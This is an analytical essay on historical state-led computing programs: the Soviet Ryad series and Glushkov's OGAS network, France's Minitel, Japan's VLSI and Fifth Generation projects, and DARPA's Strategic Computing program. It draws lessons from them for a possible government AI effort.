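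Production was the larger problem. The planners wanted to start it in 1970, but Soviet industry could not yet mass-produce integrated circuits and was only beginning to develop magnetic disks. By 1973 the program was at least three years behind. A senior planning official had spoken of 12,000 to 15,000 new-generation computers for 1971 to 1975, while the CIA expected only a few hundred Ryads in 1975. The ES-1020 was about as powerful as a Minsk-32 but cost nearly twice as much, which gave many customers little reason to want one.

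The East European allies had joined Ryad reluctantly. Several already held licences to make Western-style computers that were incompatible with it. Hungary's contribution, the small ES-1010, used a French design, possibly CII's Mitra 15.

According to the 1980 study, Soviet-bloc computers were about seven years behind the West in the mid-1970s and would match Western models of the early 1970s only in the late 1980s, a lag of some 15 years. Compatibility was part of the reason, because engineers had to wait for a design to exist before copying it, and planners could not easily change course once Soviet users had software for IBM-style machines. But the CIA gave more weight to weak components, poor supply and poor administration. Results also varied greatly within the program. The Kazan factory, which took over production of the ES-1030 from the one in Yerevan, showed better engineering on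 its next model. Soviet computers of original design would have needed the same components and factories, so copying probably set a minimum for the lag but did not cause most of it.

The CIA's judgment is not ideal evidence, since the agency had badly overestimated Soviet computing in the 1960s, but academic specialists reached a similar view. *The Soviet Bloc's United System of Computers* (1978), a survey by Davis and Goodman, describes the series as in effect a reverse-engineered System/360, backward by Western and Japanese standards but still of considerable importance. Soviet-bloc factories eventually made more than 15,000 of the machines, a real gain for a state under Western export controls.

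### Glushkov's network

While the factories struggled to make computers, some Soviet scientists wanted to link the machines together. Colonel Anatoly Kitov, a specialist in military computing, proposed a network of underground computer centers that would serve the army in wartime and help plan the economy in peacetime. The military did not want civilians using its computers, as Gerovitch explains in *Computer Networks in the Soviet Union*. Kitov bypassed the military command by writing to the party leadership, and lost his position for it.

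Viktor Glushkov, who headed the Institute of Cybernetics in Kyiv, took up the idea in 1962 and greatly expanded it. His All-State Automated System, or OGAS, would link tens of thousands of computer centers. Factories would report what they made and what they needed, and planners would use the data to adjust the whole economy in real time. He also proposed electronic payments to replace cash. The New East Digital Archive puts the cost at 20 billion rubles and the number of operators at 300,000.

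The Politburo, the Soviet Union's top decision-making body, considered the plan on October 1, 1970. Party leader Leonid Brezhnev and premier Alexei Kosygin were absent. Finance minister Vasily Garbuzov opposed the plan, reportedly because a rival agency, the Central Statistical Administration, would have controlled the network. The Politburo neither approved the plan nor fully rejected it, and the plan never got the money or authority it needed.

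Gerovitch's article *InterNyet* (2008) is one of the two standard accounts of why the Soviet Union did not build a nationwide computer network. In a shorter essay, *The Cybernetics Scare and the Origins of the Internet* (Baltic Worlds, 2009), Gerovitch describes how agencies whose power depended on controlling information wore down the reform with reviews, revisions and reorganisations. Economists at an institute in Moscow asked the Defence Ministry to open its own network to civilian use. The ministry answered that it already got all the money it asked for, and added, "If we cooperate, neither of us will get any money."

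Each ministry then built its own system, incompatible with the rest. Nautilus reports that, as a result, the number of documents circulating in the economy rose from about 4 billion a year in the early 1970s to about 800 billion in the mid-1980s. That is about 3,000 a year for every Soviet citizen, which is hard to believe as a count of actual paperwork. The claim that computers gave the ministries more data without making them share it is more plausible.

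The other standard account, Benjamin Peters's *How Not to Network a Nation* (2016), compares OGAS with ARPANET, the US Defense Department research network that opened in 1969 and grew into the internet. ARPANET had steady state funding and researchers who cooperated, while Soviet institutions competed without rules. In Peters's summary, "The capitalists behaved like socialists while the socialists behaved like capitalists." Peters rejects technical backwardness as the explanation for OGAS's failure because Soviet military networks worked.

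In a review of the book, Yee (2017) objects that OGAS failed because it was a huge project tied to the reform of an entire economy. ARPANET began with almost no fixed goals, and the United States already had the computers and telephone lines the network needed.

Considerable evidence supports Yee's view. The Moscow institute that was to help develop the planning system got its first computer in 1967 and had to put it in a local high school. Working military networks prove that Soviet engineers could build a network, but not that the country could spare tens of thousands of computer centers. Rivalry between ministries explains why nobody made a decision in 1970, but even if the Politburo had approved the network, the shortage of machines would probably have crippled it. Officials who falsified their production reports on paper could also have done the same on a terminal.

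American officials mistook these plans for a working program. In October 1962 Arthur Schlesinger, an aide to President Kennedy, warned that the Soviet commitment to cybernetics, the science of control and communication, would bring "a tremendous advantage" and perhaps a radically new production technology by 1970. Kennedy's science adviser set up an expert panel, which found little basis for the alarm. Arguments for a national AI program often cite a rival country's announcements, and this episode is a reason to check what the rival has built.

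### Minitel and the competing explanations

Both states gained a domestic source of computers for their own use, but neither closed the gap with IBM. Common explanations are a small home market, changing political aims, a lack of competition and a late start. The French case helps test these explanations, because another part of the French government built something that worked in the same years.

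Minitel was an online service that ran over the telephone network. The Direction générale des télécommunications, the state telephone administration, developed it in the late 1970s and introduced it nationally in the early 1980s. Subscribers could get a small terminal for free and use it instead of a printed directory to look up telephone numbers. To use other services, they dialled a short number and typed a code. The administration added the charge to the telephone bill and passed part of it to the company that ran the service, so even a tiny firm could collect money from strangers. By the early 1990s there were more than 6 million terminals and some 20,000 services, including banking, train tickets, mail order and many erotic chat services.

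The state owned the network and the terminals. Manufacturers built the terminals to the state's specification, and the services came mostly from private companies. The telephone administration had its own research laboratory, which made it an informed buyer, and it could pay for the terminals out of telephone revenue.

| Explanation | CII and Bull | ES EVM | Minitel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small home market | Yes | No, the whole Soviet bloc | Yes, but the service did not need exports |
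| Changing political aims | Yes, repeatedly | Little change after 1969 | Little change, even when the left took power in 1981 |
| No competition | Protected orders at home | Almost no competition | One network, thousands of competing services |
| Late start | Yes, behind IBM | Yes, behind IBM | No dominant rival |

A small home market hurt CII, which had to spread the cost of designing a mainframe over few sales. A directory for French telephone users did not have this problem because it needed only French users. But market size cannot fully explain why state-owned computer makers struggled, since the Soviet bloc was large and closed to most Western computers. Changing political aims also clearly damaged CII, most of all when France abandoned Unidata after a year of sales. Soviet computers, however, fell further behind even though Soviet policy stayed the same for two decades.

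The late-start explanation fits all three cases. CII and the Soviet factories faced IBM, whose customers already had years of software, while Minitel had no such rival. But Japan's computer makers also started behind IBM and did much better, with a government that supported several rival companies instead of one. This supports competition as an explanation, which also fits Minitel, because service providers who bored their users lost money. Three cases cannot separate the two explanations. A late start probably put France and the Soviet Union behind, and protecting suppliers probably made it harder to catch up.

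Rivalry between state agencies did not by itself make a project fail either. In the 1970s IRIA, the research institute that the Plan Calcul had created, built a computer network called Cyclades under the engineer Louis Pouzin. The telephone administration preferred its own network, Transpac, and the government stopped funding Cyclades at the end of the decade. The internet's designers used Pouzin's ideas, and Minitel ran on Transpac. French agencies fought over networks much as Soviet ministries did, but in France the telephone administration won and had the budget to build its network.

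Minitel's success did not last. Few foreign countries adopted it, and the terminals changed little while personal computers improved every year. In 1997 Prime Minister Lionel Jospin said that the national network risked holding back French use of the internet. The service closed in June 2012. The telephone administration had chosen well for the early 1980s, when nobody else sold a mass online service, but it had no good way to replace Minitel once others offered one.

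## Two Japanese programs: the VLSI project and the Fifth Generation

Japan's computer makers also started far behind IBM, but by the late 1970s they were selling machines that matched IBM's System/370 at prices 15% to 20% lower. The Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) helped them with import barriers, cheap loans and a series of research consortia. Western governments credited one of these consortia, the VLSI project (1976 to 1980), with Japan's dominance of the memory-chip market, and copied it. Another, the Fifth Generation project (1982 to 1992), promised computers that could reason but ended without a product. Mostly the same companies took part in both, so part of the difference may come from how MITI set up each project.

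*Government-Sponsored Collaborative Research to Promote Information Technology* (Ray, 1993) traces MITI's research consortia to Britain's research associations, which one of MITI's laboratory directors had admired in the late 1950s. A 1961 law gave the Japanese versions legal status and tax benefits. The first computer consortium began a year later, when Fujitsu, Oki and NEC each built part of a machine to rival IBM's 1401. The parts fitted together badly, and IBM announced the System/360 before the work was finished. In 1971 MITI promised money to the six main computer makers if they would merge into two or three groups. They refused, and agreed instead to work in pairs on a range of IBM-compatible machines. That project ran from 1972 to 1976 and received 70.3 billion yen in subsidies, more than twice what the state put into the much better-known VLSI project.

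### The VLSI project

VLSI stands for very large-scale integration, or packing around 100,000 or more components onto one chip. The most valuable use was memory. A DRAM (dynamic random-access memory) chip holds a computer's working data as electric charges in tiny cells, one for each bit. Each generation held four times as many bits as the last, from about 4,000 to 16,000 and then 64,000. Halving the width of a chip's lines makes room for four times as many cells. Manufacturers draw these lines by lithography, projecting the circuit pattern onto a silicon wafer with a light-sensitive coating. A company that could print finer lines reliably could sell the next generation sooner.

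In 1975 the Japanese press reported that IBM was planning a "Future System" that would use VLSI chips by 1980. IBM had abandoned the plan that year, but the rumour still prompted a response in Japan. Kiyonori Sakakibara's *From Imitation to Innovation* (1983), which drew on interviews and internal records, found that politicians of the ruling Liberal Democratic Party, rather than MITI or the companies, proposed that the computer makers share a laboratory. The companies wanted subsidies without supervision, and MITI doubted that rivals would cooperate. They accepted the proposal because the money depended on it. Five companies joined: Fujitsu, Hitachi, Mitsubishi Electric, NEC and Toshiba. The organisers left out Oki, which was in financial trouble, and consumer-electronics firms such as Sony and Sharp.

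The project cost a little over 70 billion yen, of which the state provided about 30 billion as interest-free loans. If the companies repaid the loans in full, the subsidy was only the interest they saved. Mariko Sakakibara's *Strategic Research Partnerships in Japan* gives a total of 130 billion yen for 1975 to 1985, with 22% from the state. That share is also about 29 billion yen, so the larger total probably includes several more years of the companies' own spending.

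The companies divided the work according to how much it would reveal to a competitor. A joint laboratory of about 100 researchers studied "common and basic" problems that every chip maker faced, such as drawing finer lines and growing purer silicon crystals. Two other laboratories did work closer to products, one for Fujitsu, Hitachi and Mitsubishi and the other for NEC and Toshiba. Each company then designed, made and sold its own chips.

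Even this limited sharing was hard to arrange. The companies argued for about a year over research topics and for half a year over where to put the joint laboratory, which ended up in a wing of NEC's research center. Yasuo Tarui, an engineer from MITI's electronics laboratory, picked the researchers himself and asked the companies to lend them. Companies supplied five of the six team leaders, and each team mixed staff from several firms. The managing director, a retired MITI official, Masato Nebashi, left the science to Tarui and worked to reduce the researchers' distrust of each other. "All I did for this four years was to drink with them," he wrote. The companies continued to evaluate their own staff, so researchers did not have to fear that a loan to the laboratory would harm their careers.

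By 1980 the joint laboratory had built three kinds of equipment that used electron beams to draw lines of a micrometre or less. The project as a whole produced more than 1,000 patent applications. Only 16% named inventors from different companies, though Tarui thought this a good sign of cooperation. Most of the money went outside the joint laboratory, which was the part of the project that foreign visitors came to see. Ray cites research by Daniel Okimoto and colleagues that the joint laboratory accounted for a minor share of the project, and a laboratory director's recollection that the NEC-Toshiba laboratory received much more.

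### How much of Japan's success did it cause?

Japanese manufacturers overtook American ones in 64K memory chips in 1981, and by 1987 they had about 80% of the DRAM market, according to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan. MITI's successor ministry, METI, reported in a 2018 white paper that Japan's share of the world market for all chips rose from 28% in 1975 to 52% in 1988. It also counted 2.2 trillion yen in sales of products that used the project's results over five years. The timing is consistent with the project having helped, but the sales figure is weak evidence of its effect, since nobody knows how much the companies would have sold without it.

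Okimoto, an American political scientist, thought Japanese companies "probably would have made such advances anyway" and that the project mainly brought them forward. There are good reasons to agree. Nippon Telegraph and Telephone, the state telephone company, had started its own VLSI project in 1975 with NEC, Hitachi and Fujitsu, so the largest firms had a second source of support. Japanese factories were also better run. At a National Academies symposium, Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, recalled that Japanese plants produced two to three times as many wafers as American ones in the same time and with the same equipment, a difference that a joint laboratory for new equipment cannot explain.

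Even if Okimoto is right, the project could still have been valuable, because being a year or two early mattered a great deal in memory chips. Prices fell quickly, and the first large producers earned most of the profit. Kiyonori Sakakibara estimated that the project's yearly spending was two or three times what the five companies could otherwise have spent on chip research. But by METI's figures, state subsidies came to at most 0.5% of the companies' total sales, so the companies could probably have afforded the work. They might still not have done it, since a manager at any one of them could reasonably have waited for the others.

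The clearest benefit went to firms outside the consortium. Nikon and Canon supplied equipment for the project as paid contractors, with no right to its results. Nikon introduced its first stepper, a lithography machine that prints a wafer one small area at a time, in 1980, and Canon followed in 1983. An American company, GCA, had held about 90% of the stepper market. Sigurdson (2004) reports in *VLSI Revisited* that some company insiders argue only the equipment makers gained. Fujimura (2009), in *Semiconductor Consortia in Japan*, thinks the better equipment also made the chip makers competitive, which seems more plausible because they were the first to buy it.

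The VLSI project's planners expected ordinary light to be useless for printing the finest lines on chips, so they put most of their lithography research into electron beams and X-rays. But engineers kept improving optical machines, and the industry did not need electron beams for mass production in the 1980s. The mistake did little harm because the companies could use whatever worked.

### Copying the VLSI project

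In 1987 American chip makers and the US government founded SEMATECH, a consortium modelled on the VLSI project. By 1996 its budget had reached $1.7 billion, half of it public. After debating whether to develop manufacturing processes themselves, its members decided in 1989 to strengthen American makers of chip-making equipment. The US market share stopped falling in the early 1990s. The General Accounting Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, found in *Federal Research* (1992) that SEMATECH had shown a government-industry alliance could improve an industry's technical position, but was unsure whether this could be repeated. Another of its reports, *SEMATECH's Technological Progress and Proposed R&D Program*, found it unclear how much the consortium had contributed to the recovery.

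A competing explanation is that American companies had largely switched from memory chips to processors and other logic chips, just as demand for personal computers took off. Meanwhile, Korean and Taiwanese firms took memory customers from Japan. SEMATECH probably helped American equipment makers, but it did not win back the memory market, whose loss had prompted its creation.

Japan's later attempts to repeat its success with the VLSI project are more instructive. From 1996 onwards, the government and industry set up about a dozen chip consortia. One of the first, ASET, filed 246 patent applications but produced little that manufacturers valued. Fujimura attributes this to a change in chip making. In the late 1970s, the lithography machine largely determined how small a chip's features could be, so the VLSI researchers could concentrate on the equipment. By 2000, a new insulating material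 might require a new transistor design, which might in turn require a different material. Two consortia in the same building, MIRAI and Selete, split the work into materials and transistors but ended up doing nearly the same research, because neither could be studied usefully without the other. They learned of each other's results mainly at public seminars.

### A computer that would reason

MITI began planning its next large computing project in 1979, while the VLSI project was still running. Japanese hardware had nearly caught up, and the ministry wanted to answer the charge that Japan only imitated. A committee held more than 100 meetings and presented its plan at an international conference in October 1981. The committee proposed "Fifth Generation" computers that would understand spoken instructions, reason as people do and explain their conclusions. It planned to have a prototype with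 1,000 processors working at once by the early 1990s.

The planners intended to get there through logic programming. In most programming languages, a programmer writes the steps a computer must carry out. In a logic programming language such as Prolog, the programmer writes facts and rules, and the computer searches for an answer that follows from them. A complete program can be three lines long:

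```
parent(hana, ken).
parent(ken, yui).
grandparent(X, Z) :- parent(X, Y), parent(Y, Z).
```

The first two lines are the facts that Hana is a parent of Ken and Ken is a parent of Yui. The third is the rule that X is a grandparent of Z if X is a parent of some Y and Y is a parent of Z. If a user asks whose grandparent Hana is, the computer puts Hana in place of X, looks for a child of hers and finds Ken. It then looks for a child of Ken's and answers "Yui". This takes three logical inferences, one to match the rule and two to match the facts. The planned prototype would perform between 100 million and 1 billion inferences a second.

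Parallel inference splits such a search among several processors. If Hana had four children, four processors could each look for the children of one of them, which would be faster than one processor checking all four in turn. The method works less well when each step needs the result of the one before, as with Ken and Yui.

This was a reasonable approach to artificial intelligence in 1981, because the most promising AI products were expert systems. An expert system stores a specialist's knowledge as rules, for example that a patient with a fever and a stiff neck needs a test for meningitis, and applies them to each case. More rules mean more searching, so a machine that searched very fast looked like the natural next step.

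### ICOT and its machines

In 1982 MITI set up the Institute for New Generation Computer Technology (ICOT) in Tokyo under Kazuhiro Fuchi. Eight manufacturers lent it researchers: the five VLSI companies plus Oki, Matsushita and Sharp. It had about 50 researchers in 1985 and about 100 by the end of 1990. During its first ten years 184 people worked there, none of them over 35. MITI had expected the companies to match its spending, but they sent only researchers, and the government paid for them. ICOT also paid the companies to build hardware. According to a study that Ray cites, only the company that had agreed to build the hardware showed any enthusiasm.

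Estimates of the Fifth Generation project's cost range from about 54 to 57 billion yen. Koichi Furukawa of Keio University, in an account reproduced in Kahaner's *Fifth Generation Computer System (FGCS) summary* (1993), gives about 8 billion for the first three years, 22 billion for the next four, 21 billion for 1989 to 1991 and 3.6 billion for 1992, a total of just under 55 billion. Ishikawa (1993), in *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project*, gives 54.15 billion for the main project. An encyclopedia article, *Fifth Generation Computer*, gives just under 57 billion for 1982 to 1994, probably because that period includes a follow-on project that ended in March 1995. Dollar figures range from $320 million to $417 million, mostly because the yen's exchange rate changed so much.

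ICOT first built a workstation for Prolog, called PSI, with an operating system written entirely in a version of the language. Prolog was a poor fit for parallel machines because it tries possible answers in a fixed order. The ICOT researcher Kazunori Ueda built on British and Israeli work to design GHC, a language that allowed many parts of a program to run at once, each waiting only for the values it needed. The project's main programming language, KL1, was based on GHC. The final machines were called Parallel Inference Machines. The largest on display in June 1992 had 256 of the planned 1,000 processors, and MITI extended the project by a year to pursue the full number.

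### Why nobody used them

ICOT's machines ran logic programs and little else. Meanwhile, companies such as Sun Microsystems were selling workstations with general-purpose processors, which ran all kinds of software and became faster every year. A manufacturer that sold many thousands of a processor could spread the cost of designing the next one over those sales. ICOT had only a handful of experimental machines, so even a better design would soon have fallen behind. ICOT's larger programs needed its own hardware. A version of its programming language ran on ordinary computers, but it was too slow for anything except learning the language.

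Demand for expert systems was also lower than expected. Companies found that extracting rules from specialists was slow and that the programs failed on cases the rules didn't cover. By the early 1990s, MITI's partner organisation for the project accepted that AI would not spread much further without better ways of developing it. By then, many researchers had turned to neural networks, which learn from examples instead of following written rules and were not part of ICOT's plan.

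MITI found it difficult to change course. Ray cites a March 1992 article in *Nature* that blamed the budget process, because MITI had told the Ministry of Finance it would build a 1,000-processor machine and so had to keep trying. The companies found it easier to change course, and NEC removed its logo from the equipment it had supplied for the 1992 exhibition. Tech Monitor reported that the manufacturers had built one-off prototypes and put none into production. MITI gave the software away, and the follow-on project spent two years rewriting it for ordinary computers.

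### The case for the project

MITI's defenders reply that critics judge the project by the wrong standard. Nakamura and Shibuya (1996), in *Japan's technology policy*, argue that the state was paying for basic research to benefit the whole world, not to make Japan more competitive, and that the project succeeded by that measure.

Furukawa's account of the Fifth Generation project describes a deliberate move from catching up to contributing to science, and MITI invited foreign institutions to take part from the start. Releasing the software for free was consistent with that aim, even if it was also the only thing left to do with it. But the 1981 plan promised more than research. Planners spoke of computers for the 1990s that would make office workers more productive and ease the shortage of software. *Some Reflections on the Fifth Generation Project*, by the Swedish computer scientists Haridi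 and Sundström, interprets one aim as providing tools for applications that would be in growing demand in the 1990s. According to the National Academies, ICOT's leaders later described the work as "pre-pre-competitive" research, which was accurate but differed from how they had first presented the project to the world.

The most useful evaluation is by Shapiro (1992), an Israeli computer scientist whose work had influenced GHC and who therefore had reason to judge the project favorably. He thought it had met its technical goals and raised Japan's standing. He said the applications showed that the approach was practical but not that it was better than others, because ICOT's own staff had written them in an artificial setting. He proposed giving research groups around the world about 10 million yen a year each to apply the software to their own problems. Some other invited evaluators called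 the investment in hardware a mistake.

Philip Treleaven's *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project* made the strongest claims for the project in June 1992. Treleaven, a computer scientist at University College London who had worked briefly at ICOT, thought the project had pushed Japanese companies to take software seriously but had affected Europe more. Before 1981, European companies and universities had little contact with each other, especially across borders. The European Commission responded to the Japanese announcement with a joint research program, ESPRIT, and Britain responded with one called Alvey. Treleaven's department came to work more closely with Philips, Siemens and Thomson than with any British company. The US Strategic Computing program was also partly a response to the Japanese announcement.

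The Fifth Generation influenced Europe through its announcement, not through the ten years of research that followed. Britain's Alvey program brought universities and companies together, but it did not make the companies more competitive, which was its main justification. Its official evaluators, among them Ray, found that British firms lost market share during the program and that some of the largest came under foreign ownership.

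Treleaven also argued that logic was the only choice in 1982, since neural networks were about seven years away. This is a better defense of choosing logic than of sticking with it, because a ten-year plan made before good alternatives exist should leave room for them to appear.

### What differed

| | VLSI project | Fifth Generation |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Chip lines about one micrometre wide, to match IBM | A new kind of computer |
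| Who chose the direction | The companies and a state engineer, after a year of argument | A committee under MITI, then ICOT |
| Companies' own money | About 40 billion yen | None, only staff at the state's expense |
| Average spending per year | About 18 billion yen | About 5 billion yen |
| First users | The companies' own chip factories | Researchers |

The VLSI researchers knew what success would look like and could check their results under a microscope. When the Fifth Generation project began in 1982, nobody could say what a reasoning machine should be able to do by 1986, so there was no obvious point at which to conclude that the approach was failing. But a known target does not guarantee success. The 1962 consortium knew exactly which IBM computer it wanted to match, and IBM replaced that computer before the consortium could match it.

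The companies' stake mattered for a similar reason. Firms that were spending their own money on the VLSI project, and expected to make chips with the results, had good reason to argue over the plan before it began. Those that lent staff to ICOT risked little by keeping quiet. But company money was not enough either. From 1985 MITI ran a third project, Sigma, to develop better tools for writing software. It cost 25 billion yen over about five years, and nearly 200 organisations took part, with the companies paying according to their turnover. The tools were no better than those already on sale, and almost nobody bought them. Sigma's failure suggests that excessive ambition was not the Fifth Generation's only problem. MITI was consistently worse at software than at hardware, where the companies already had skilled engineers and factories.

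The two projects also support part of Thierer's objection that officials are bad at choosing technologies. The VLSI planners chose electron-beam lithography and the Fifth Generation planners chose logic programming, and both were wrong about what industry would use within ten years. The five chip makers in the VLSI project had their own laboratories and could ignore the mistake, but ICOT's whole purpose depended on logic programming. MITI seems to have recognized the problem, because its next program, Real World Computing, started several approaches together and planned to choose between them halfway through.

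A government trying to match the best AI models already on the market would have a target more like the VLSI project's, at least until the leading companies moved ahead. A government looking for a successor to today's methods would be closer to ICOT's position. The state didn't manufacture anything itself in either project, so the two projects are weak evidence about a government that wanted to build and run the models too.

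Evidence from more consortia complicates the usual lesson that governments should stick to practical work. In *When Do Research Consortia Work Well and Why?* (2002), Branstetter and Sakakibara used data on about 145 Japanese consortia formed between 1980 and 1992 to compare each company's patents in the relevant field before and after it joined. Consortia did better when they focused on basic research and when members worked on similar technologies, and probably worse when members competed directly for customers. How much a consortium spent made little difference. The Fifth Generation was a basic-research project and the VLSI members were fierce rivals, so from these findings alone one would expect the Fifth Generation to have the better reputation.

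Part of the answer is that patents measure inventions, and the Fifth Generation did not lack inventions. In an earlier survey by Mariko Sakakibara, managers whose companies had joined such consortia mostly valued the training their researchers received, and did not consider the projects critical to their competitive position. Even the Fifth Generation's critics conceded that benefit. A June 1992 New York Times report, reproduced in Watkins's *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*, credited the project with training hundreds or perhaps thousands of engineers in advanced computer science.

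## The US Strategic Computing program, 1983 to 1993

Strategic Computing is the closest precedent for a government program to build advanced AI. From 1983 to 1993 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds long-range research for the Pentagon, spent about $1 billion on it in addition to its normal computing budget. The goal was to build intelligent machines that could see, hear, speak and reason somewhat as people do. The program produced a planning system for the Navy, much better speech recognition and a new kind of supercomputer, but no intelligent machine.

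DARPA commissioned a history of the program in 1992 but withdrew its support before the historians, Roland and Shiman, had finished. They write in *Strategic Computing* (2002) that the new head of DARPA's computing office thought a favorable book would look like a whitewash and a critical one would help the agency's enemies. They never got full access to DARPA's files, but they interviewed many of the people involved, who disagreed about what the program had been for.

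### Program managers instead of laboratories

DARPA runs no laboratories. Its program managers, who are technical specialists, choose projects in their own fields, and universities and companies do the research under contract. In April 1987, for example, DARPA published a call for ideas on parallel computing. Review teams sorted the 38 proposals, and officials awarded 15 contracts worth about $55.7 million, according to GAO's *High Performance Computing* (1993), an audit for Congress. Other agencies drew up about two-thirds of DARPA's contracts. This kept DARPA small, though Roland and Shiman, who waited eight months for their own contract, thought it had just moved its bureaucracy elsewhere.

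From 1962 DARPA's Information Processing Techniques Office paid for the ARPANET and built up the AI groups at MIT, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford, largely by picking good researchers and leaving them alone. This approach worked well. From about 1970, however, Congress and DARPA's directors wanted clearer military uses for the money, according to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999). Strategic Computing tried to combine freedom for researchers with clear military uses.

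### A pyramid and a timetable

Robert Kahn, who had worked on the ARPANET and then headed the computing office, designed the program as a pyramid in which each layer would supply the one above it.

1. At the bottom were shared facilities, such as research computers and a service for making experimental chips.
2. Next came faster chips.
3. The chips would go into parallel computers, which split a problem among many processors.
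4. These computers would run AI software for vision, speech, natural language and expert systems, the rule-following programs that had also inspired Japan's Fifth Generation project.
5. The software would make three military applications possible.

Kahn cared most about the lower layers. He thought nobody could predict research in detail, so DARPA should strengthen the whole field and see what uses emerged. Robert Cooper, DARPA's director, believed in the program too, but he had to persuade Congress to fund it. He expected its members to ask which weapons they would get, and when.

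In September 1983, while Kahn was in hospital, Cooper had Lynn Conway rewrite the plan around the applications. Conway was a computer scientist who had just arrived from Xerox. Kahn found the new version "inflammatory", and agreed to add dates and milestones only if the document had no named author. Under the plan, which appeared in October, the Army would get an autonomous land vehicle for scouting, the Air Force a "pilot's associate" to advise crews in flight, and the Navy a battle-management system for planning operations.

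The targets were ambitious. The land vehicle was to cover 50 kilometres of open country at up to 60 kilometres an hour, avoid obstacles and report what it saw. The planners thought this would take an expert system with about 6,500 rules that could apply 7,000 rules a second. Existing expert systems had about 2,000 rules and applied 50 to 100 a second. The vehicle's vision software would need a computer hundreds or thousands of times faster than those available, and small enough for the vehicle to carry.

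Roland and Shiman argue that Kahn's pyramid and Cooper's timetable contradicted each other. Application managers had to design systems around components that nobody had invented yet. If the research was ambitious, they couldn't count on the components arriving on time and had to build with existing parts, so the applications would do little to advance the research.

But Cooper's version won the funding, helped by Reagan's defence build-up and alarm about the Fifth Generation. Congress provided new money, so no existing computing project had to shrink. Kahn's approach may have been better research policy, but there is little reason to think Congress would have paid $1 billion for it.

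### One application out of three

The aerospace company Martin Marietta won the $10.6 million, 42-month contract for the land vehicle, and the University of Maryland supplied the first vision software. Clinton Kelly, the DARPA official who promoted the vehicle, had asked researchers what they could achieve and by when. He thought their answers too cautious and "sort of added twenty percent", according to a study of the three applications by the Good Science Project, a research policy group.

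In May 1985 the vehicle followed a road for about 1,000 metres in about 1,000 seconds, a slow walking pace. By the end of 1986 it could travel at 20 kilometres an hour on a course with intersections and some obstacles. The public demonstrations went well, but each could take six months to prepare, and Martin Marietta increasingly wrote software just to pass the next one. One program for avoiding obstacles worked on the demonstration road but not in a parking lot. Changes in light or shadow could make the vehicle behave quite differently from one day to the next.

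In late 1987 Takeo Kanade of Carnegie Mellon told a review panel that the company was looking for existing techniques instead of using the new research that DARPA was paying for. DARPA dropped the milestones and cancelled the project in April 1988. The Army had never seen a need for a robot scout and had not committed any money to developing one.

Ronald Ohlander, the program manager for AI, had anticipated the problem. In 1986 DARPA began paying Carnegie Mellon to build its own test vehicles, called NavLab. The first two cost $1.2 million. Researchers could ride along and fix the software on the road. Carnegie Mellon had no speed targets to meet, so it could try methods that were slow but promising and wait for faster computers. NavLab was still running when Roland and Shiman finished their book. It could not do what the 1983 plan had promised, but it was far better than any autonomous vehicle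 of 1983.

The comparison between Martin Marietta and Carnegie Mellon suggests that demonstration deadlines held the research back. It isn't conclusive, because Carnegie Mellon also knew far more about computer vision, and a good university group might have coped better with the same deadlines.

The pilot's associate had a much keener customer in the Air Force, whose own engineers largely directed the work. The main contractors, McDonnell and Lockheed, paid half the development costs because they hoped to win the contract for the next fighter aircraft. The design combined five expert systems for tasks such as planning the mission and monitoring the aircraft. In a March 1988 simulation, Lockheed's version dealt with a stuck fuel valve and advised the pilot on evasive action, but it took 180 minutes to process a 30-minute flight.

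Faster computers could close that gap, but the software problems were harder. The five systems sometimes gave the pilot conflicting advice, and nobody could make them recognize certain maneuvers reliably. By about 1991 it was clear that the associate would not reach the cockpit. Two Air Force officers who ran the project wrote that year that it "often needed nonexistent technology", the flaw that Roland and Shiman saw in the timetable.

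Naval battle management did work. In 1985 the developers installed computers in a room near the Pacific Fleet's headquarters at Pearl Harbor. The computers received the same data as the headquarters but could not affect operations. Naval staff tried out each version and told the developers what to change. By 1987 the first expert system could do in 90 minutes some planning work that had taken 15 hours. Carnegie Mellon helped build a related system for use on ships. Most of its researchers had no security clearance, so they worked with invented data, and they gave the Navy an updated version twice a year.

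The Navy had helped to pay for the work, but a committed user was not enough to make a project succeed. The Air Force was also committed, and its project failed. Users could not supply methods that did not yet exist, even if they told the developers what was wrong. The Navy's task was probably also easier, because a fleet planner, unlike a fighter pilot, can wait an hour for an answer.

### Results lower down the pyramid

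Speech recognition was the program's clearest success in AI. DARPA had funded it from 1971 to 1976, then stopped after a dispute about whether the systems had met their targets. When funding resumed in 1984, DARPA and the researchers agreed on the tests first, which nobody had fully done in 1971. Annual evaluations, run with the National Bureau of Standards, let researchers from companies and foreign universities compare their methods. The National Research Council credits these evaluations with moving the best methods quickly into products, though critics thought they discouraged unusual ideas.

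By 1987 a Carnegie Mellon system could recognize 1,000 words in real time with more than 90% accuracy. The program eventually met or exceeded its speech targets, which included recognizing a 10,000-word vocabulary in an office. The most successful method used statistics to estimate how likely one sound or word was to follow another. It drew little on the expert systems that dominated AI at the time, which relied on rules written by specialists.

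The program's work on expert systems and vision fell short of its goals. DARPA had wanted a general-purpose expert system that users could adapt to any subject by adding rules, but its contractors never got the different methods of reasoning to work together in one program. Vision software could not consistently turn millions of data points into a description of what the camera saw. Neural networks, on which today's leading AI models depend, influenced the program in the late 1980s, but interest in them faded again before the program ended. The program's planners were right that AI would need large parallel computers, but they mostly backed the wrong kind of software to run on them.

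DARPA also spent money on computers specialised for LISP, the main programming language of AI research, just as cheaper general-purpose workstations were overtaking them. The Fifth Generation project had made a similar mistake, but DARPA was buying machines from suppliers instead of designing its own, and it soon switched to workstations.

The most striking claim for the program's value is about DART, a logistics planner that the US military used in the 1991 Gulf War. DART came from a joint DARPA and Air Force initiative that began in 1989. According to *Smart Planning* (Tate, 1996), a 1994 Commerce Department report stated that DART alone had repaid everything the government had spent on AI research in 30 years. Roland and Shiman repeat a weaker version, that DART justified the AI spending within Strategic Computing.

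Tate was introducing a volume by researchers who took part in the initiative, and he does not explain the calculation. According to the National Research Council, federal agencies spent just over $1 billion on AI from 1984 to 1988 alone, so the stronger claim can be true only if one piece of software saved an enormous amount of money in a short war. Tate's statement is good evidence that the military found DART useful, but poor evidence of how much money it saved.

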